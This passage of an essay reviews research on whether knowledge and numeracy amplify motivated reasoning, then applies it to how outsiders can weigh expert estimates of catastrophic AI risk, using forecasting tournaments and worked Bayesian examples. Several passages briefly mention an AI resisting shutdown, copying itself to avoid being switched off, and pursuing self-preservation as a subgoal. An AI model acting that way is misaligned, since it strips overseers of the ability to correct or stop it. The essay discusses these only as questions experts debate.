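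This explanation works less well for Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledgeable students' attitudes moved further apart. After reading the study, the original Anna should be 92 percent sure that bans work and Ben 43 percent sure. Both have moved towards the study's conclusion, and the gap between them has narrowed from 60 points to 49.

Prior beliefs should also matter less when people only have to say what a table shows. As Gustafsson and colleagues point out, that question has a right answer whatever the reader believes. But beliefs might still affect the answer if a reader misunderstands the question or sensibly double-checks a result that seems unlikely.

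Stagnaro and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring what participants believed about the policy before they saw the table. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer matched their prior belief. They were also 8 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political side, down from 9 before prior beliefs were taken into account. Numeracy didn't significantly change either effect. Prior beliefs therefore explain little of the partisan gap in this study. But survey answers measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining gap could come from expectations.

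Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 American adults and found that numerate people were no more biased than others when they classified participants by political identity. The motivated numeracy pattern did appear when they classified participants by their prior attitude to gun control's effect on crime, which would fit the idea that numerate people rely more on what they already believe. But only about half the participants saw the gun problem, and Yu and Opfer registered their plan after analysing data from 429 people. Stagnaro's larger study, which found no such pattern, deserves more weight.

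### Does disposition do better?

Work by Keith Stanovich and Richard West gives some reason to think that impartiality depends on inclination more than ability. As Ballarini and Sloman recount, Stanovich and West found in 2008 that more intelligent people were less biased mainly in studies that cued participants to set their own views aside. In 2013, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reported that without such a cue, intelligence was unrelated to myside bias. Intelligent people can apparently reason more fairly than others when prompted, but are no more likely to do so on their own. This is close to Galef's view that what people lack is motivation.

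Researchers have struggled to find a measurable trait that supplies this motivation. Hutmacher and colleagues found that need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard, was unrelated to how far people's judgments followed their attitudes. Kahan and Jonathan Corbin tested actively open-minded thinking, which seems a better candidate, and reported in 2016 that Americans who scored higher on it were more politically divided over climate change than those who scored lower. Their study has the same limits as Kahan's climate survey, and its scale, as Galef noted, doesn't measure how people actually think.

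Kahan has had more encouraging results with science curiosity, the desire to seek out scientific information for its own sake. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (2017), he and his colleagues found that more curious people on both the left and the right saw climate change as a greater risk. In an experiment where participants chose between news stories about the climate, curious people tended to pick the one with surprising findings, even when it went against their politics. That tendency would counteract the one-sided reading that Taber and Lodge observed. But the experiment doesn't show that curious people judge what they read more fairly, and a curious conservative who picks an alarming story about melting ice may still find reasons to dismiss it.

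## What this implies for expert judgment on AI risk

The idea that knowledge can increase bias appeared early in AI safety writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) applied research on bias to threats to humanity in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and is now among the best-known people warning that AI will cause human extinction. His short essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, published in April 2007, presents Taber and Lodge's predictions, including the sophistication effect, as confirmed.

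Yudkowsky describes an acquaintance who learned that experts are overconfident and concluded that he couldn't trust them. The man then gave an elaborate forecast of his own without similar doubts about it. Yudkowsky told him that clever people are good at arguing away what they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without pointing to a flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that works equally well against anything anyone says.

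AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from prominent figures ranging from 0 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton, another AI researcher) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky). They are all clever and well informed, and most of them must be badly wrong. The research might seem to give outsiders a reason to trust such experts less because of their brilliance, since if cleverness feeds motivated reasoning, they may be especially good at fooling themselves.

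This inference depends on the amplification claim, which Stagnaro and colleagues' large study did not support. It also assumes that findings about the public apply to professionals working on their own subject, and that AI experts have a motive strong enough to distort their judgment.

### Judges, officials and researchers

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, compared 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants applied a statute to invented cases whose details would appeal to some cultural groups and annoy others. In one case, they had to say whether an officer had broken a disclosure law by alerting a family-counselling centre. Some read that the centre was pro-choice and others that it opposed abortion.

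The centre's position on abortion should not have affected the verdict. When the centre was pro-choice, two culturally opposed groups among the public gave nearly the same answer, with 52 and 53 percent finding a violation. Kahan reports that the groups diverged when the centre opposed abortion, with 60 percent of the more egalitarian and individualist group finding a violation.

The judges' and lawyers' answers to legal questions did not follow their cultural values. The students' answers followed theirs only modestly less than the public's did, although some of the students were at Harvard and Yale. The judges were not neutral in general, since they divided along cultural lines over climate change and marijuana, as the public did.

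Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from bias, but only in legal reasoning. They couldn't assign people to become judges, so it is also possible that fair-minded lawyers are more likely to become judges. Either way, the result counts against the idea that expertise makes bias worse. An earlier sample of state judges scored well above the public on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

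Kahan and colleagues think professional judgment depends on recognising patterns, a skill people develop by reviewing their successes and failures over many cases. AI researchers get plenty of this practice at training models, but none at predicting whether a system far more capable than any person would escape control, because nobody has seen a case yet. The study therefore gives more reason to trust their judgment about engineering than about catastrophic risk.

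Officials did worse than judges. For *Biased Policy Professionals* (2018), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the British government's Department for International Development. They reused Kahan's skin cream problem but replaced his gun control version with one about the minimum wage. It asked whether an invented table showed that increasing the minimum wage raised or lowered the incomes of the poorest 40 percent. On this version, 45 percent answered correctly, compared with 65 percent on the skin cream version.

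The officials also rated how strongly they favoured more equal incomes. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage had hurt the poor, the most egalitarian officials were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those with neutral views. When the data showed that it had helped, the officials who most favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly than the neutral group. These effects are modest, and they measure ideological bias better than the 20-point drop in accuracy between the skin cream and wage problems, which could have occurred partly because the wage problem was harder.

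Banuri and colleagues found that the drop was not significantly smaller or larger among officials who had degrees in economics or development, or who worked on poverty, than among other officials. This finding gives some support to the insufficiency claim and none to the amplification claim.

The officials answered an online survey alone, whereas institutions usually have colleagues check important work. In a follow-up, 81 participants at a retreat for the department's economists answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the wage problem rose by 12 percent, though part of the increase may have come from seeing the problem twice.

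A study of researchers doing their own job is closer to the case of AI experts. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed an experiment in which 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total, used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Before they began, the researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed.

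On average, pro-immigration teams estimated a slightly positive effect (0.014) and anti-immigration teams a slightly negative one (−0.019). This gap of 0.033 grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and several other characteristics. They say the gap arose because the teams chose different statistical models.

The finding may not be robust. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that went against the hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect is no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant only in Borjas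 and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions. But the effect is weak evidence of bias, because it is small in the raw data and depends heavily on how one classifies disciplines. Few of the teams opposed immigration, so the data don't provide strong evidence against bias either.

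### Who has a motive

Kahan expects identity-protective cognition only on questions that have become badges of loyalty to rival groups. For experts, those groups may be professional circles as much as political parties. AI risk shows signs of becoming such a badge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) notes that online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

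Another of Kahan's conditions fits AI risk less well. He argues that being wrong about the climate does a voter no harm, because her opinion changes nothing. But the opinion of someone who runs an AI company affects what it builds, and any catastrophe would harm him too, so self-interest gives him some reason to get the answer right.

People on every side may have other motives. Those at AI companies may have salaries, shares and professional pride that depend on continued development, so they have reason to hope it is safe. Safety advocates may depend on grants and jobs that exist because people take the danger seriously, and many of their friends may share their fears. A sceptic who has spent years calling the danger science fiction would find it embarrassing to change his mind, and an academic may resent a field that draws money and students away from his own. We can't infer from these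 motives how much they distort anyone's judgment.

People who profit from AI don't always give low estimates of its danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent, while their companies have carried on building AI. If financial interest mainly made people play down the danger, these figures should be lower. But a company may benefit from making its technology sound powerful. Financial interest could also bias a different belief, such as that the world is safer if one's own company builds the technology before a rival does. An executive who believes this can freely admit the danger while the company keeps building.

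### Knowledge and disagreement among AI experts

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. He asked how well they knew several AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21 percent knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), statistically accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in agreement.

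Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. About 90 percent of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

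Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's opinions, which counts a little against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. But each reading took less than five minutes, which is far too little time to learn the literature.

Participants' preferences did correlate with their beliefs. Those who wanted AI better than the best human scientists to arrive soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who never wanted anyone to build it averaged 1.8. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but so could sound reasoning, because someone who believes that an off switch will work has less reason to want a delay.

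The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a more thorough attempt to learn why informed people disagree. In 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all specialists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events across many subjects. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group.

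The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with both giving about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically important mental tasks by 2100.

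The institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible cause. One reader commented that the two sides' motives were unequal, because the safety specialists are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. That is a fair reason to be a little more cautious about the specialists. But superforecasters have reputations too, and those in this group tended to assume that the world changes slowly, an assumption they may be reluctant to give up.

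Different starting estimates could keep the groups in disagreement even without motivated reasoning. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent should move to 77 percent, but someone who starts at 0.1 percent should move only to 1 percent. Most people would call such evidence strong, so the sceptic looks stubborn even after responding to it correctly.

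Different starting points don't fully explain the disagreement, because people can also treat each other's opinions as evidence. If the specialists and the superforecasters had respected each other's judgment as much as their own, their forecasts should have moved much closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group moved the other much in a larger tournament either, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Each group evidently discounted the other's judgment heavily, and we can't tell from the results which group was right to do so.

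### What forecasters can be scored on

That tournament took place in 2022, with 169 participants, and some of its questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened on four measures of AI progress. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

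Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists, who knew more about AI and arguably had more reason to be excited about it, came closer than the superforecasters. This doesn't fit well with the idea that experts mostly use their intelligence to defend what they hope or fear. Enthusiasm may still have influenced their forecasts, since specialists also expected faster progress in green technology, where they were less accurate than superforecasters. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may generally lean towards predicting rapid change, which makes them more accurate when change is rapid. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

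A good record of predicting AI progress is also weak evidence that someone is right about catastrophe. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to an existential catastrophe. Someone can correctly predict when AI will solve olympiad problems and still be wrong about whether people will be able to control it.

Experts also disagree widely with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later round, which repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Asking the same people again lets researchers see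 whether they change their minds as AI develops.

The participants in the 2023 debate did find some nearer-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would make the specialists less worried. But the institute expected that answering one of the best such questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Outsiders will therefore have to judge experts' opinions on catastrophe without a track record to check them against.

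### How much to discount an expert

A motive makes an expert's opinion less informative. For comparison, here is an invented example of an expert without one. Suppose you think a claim about AI has a 50 percent chance of being true, and an expert with no stake in it would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. If she endorses it, your estimate should rise to 80 percent, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

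Another expert, who wants the claim to be true, would endorse it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. His endorsement should raise your probability only to 60 percent, because he would often endorse the claim even if it were false. The table also shows the probability you should assign to the claim if each expert rejects it.

| What the expert says | Expert with no motive | Expert who wants the claim to be true |
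|---|---|---|
| Endorses it | 80% | 60% |
| Rejects it | 20% | 20% |

With these numbers, the motivated expert's rejection is as strong evidence as the neutral expert's. He rarely says anything he doesn't want to be true, so it is worth listening when he does. The same is true of a safety advocate who lowers her estimate of the danger or a company researcher who raises his, provided that the change really goes against their interests.

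Even a motivated expert can be more informative than a motivated amateur. An amateur with the same hopes might endorse the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false, in which case her endorsement should raise your confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. Trusting experts less than amateurs would be justified only if the bias that knowledge adds outweighed the ways it improves their judgment.

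An expert's motive also doesn't refute their argument. If an expert argues that an AI system would resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goal while off, you can ask whether the system would have such a goal and whether it could act on it. The expert's salary doesn't affect the answer to either question. Motive matters more when you can't check the argument yourself, or when you have seen only the arguments that the expert chose to publish.

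This is one reason to ask experts for more than a probability estimate. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert who answers both questions gives outsiders evidence to examine, including evidence the expert would rather not discuss.

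Yudkowsky's acquaintance doubted experts in general but not himself. Doubting only the experts you disagree with is a similar mistake, and the invented numbers show how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the expert who wants the claim to be true endorses it, while another, who wants just as strongly for it to be false, independently rejects it. If you discount both opinions for motive, they cancel out and you stay at 50 percent. If you discount only the first and treat the second as neutral, you fall to 27 percent. If you discount only the second, you rise to 73 percent.
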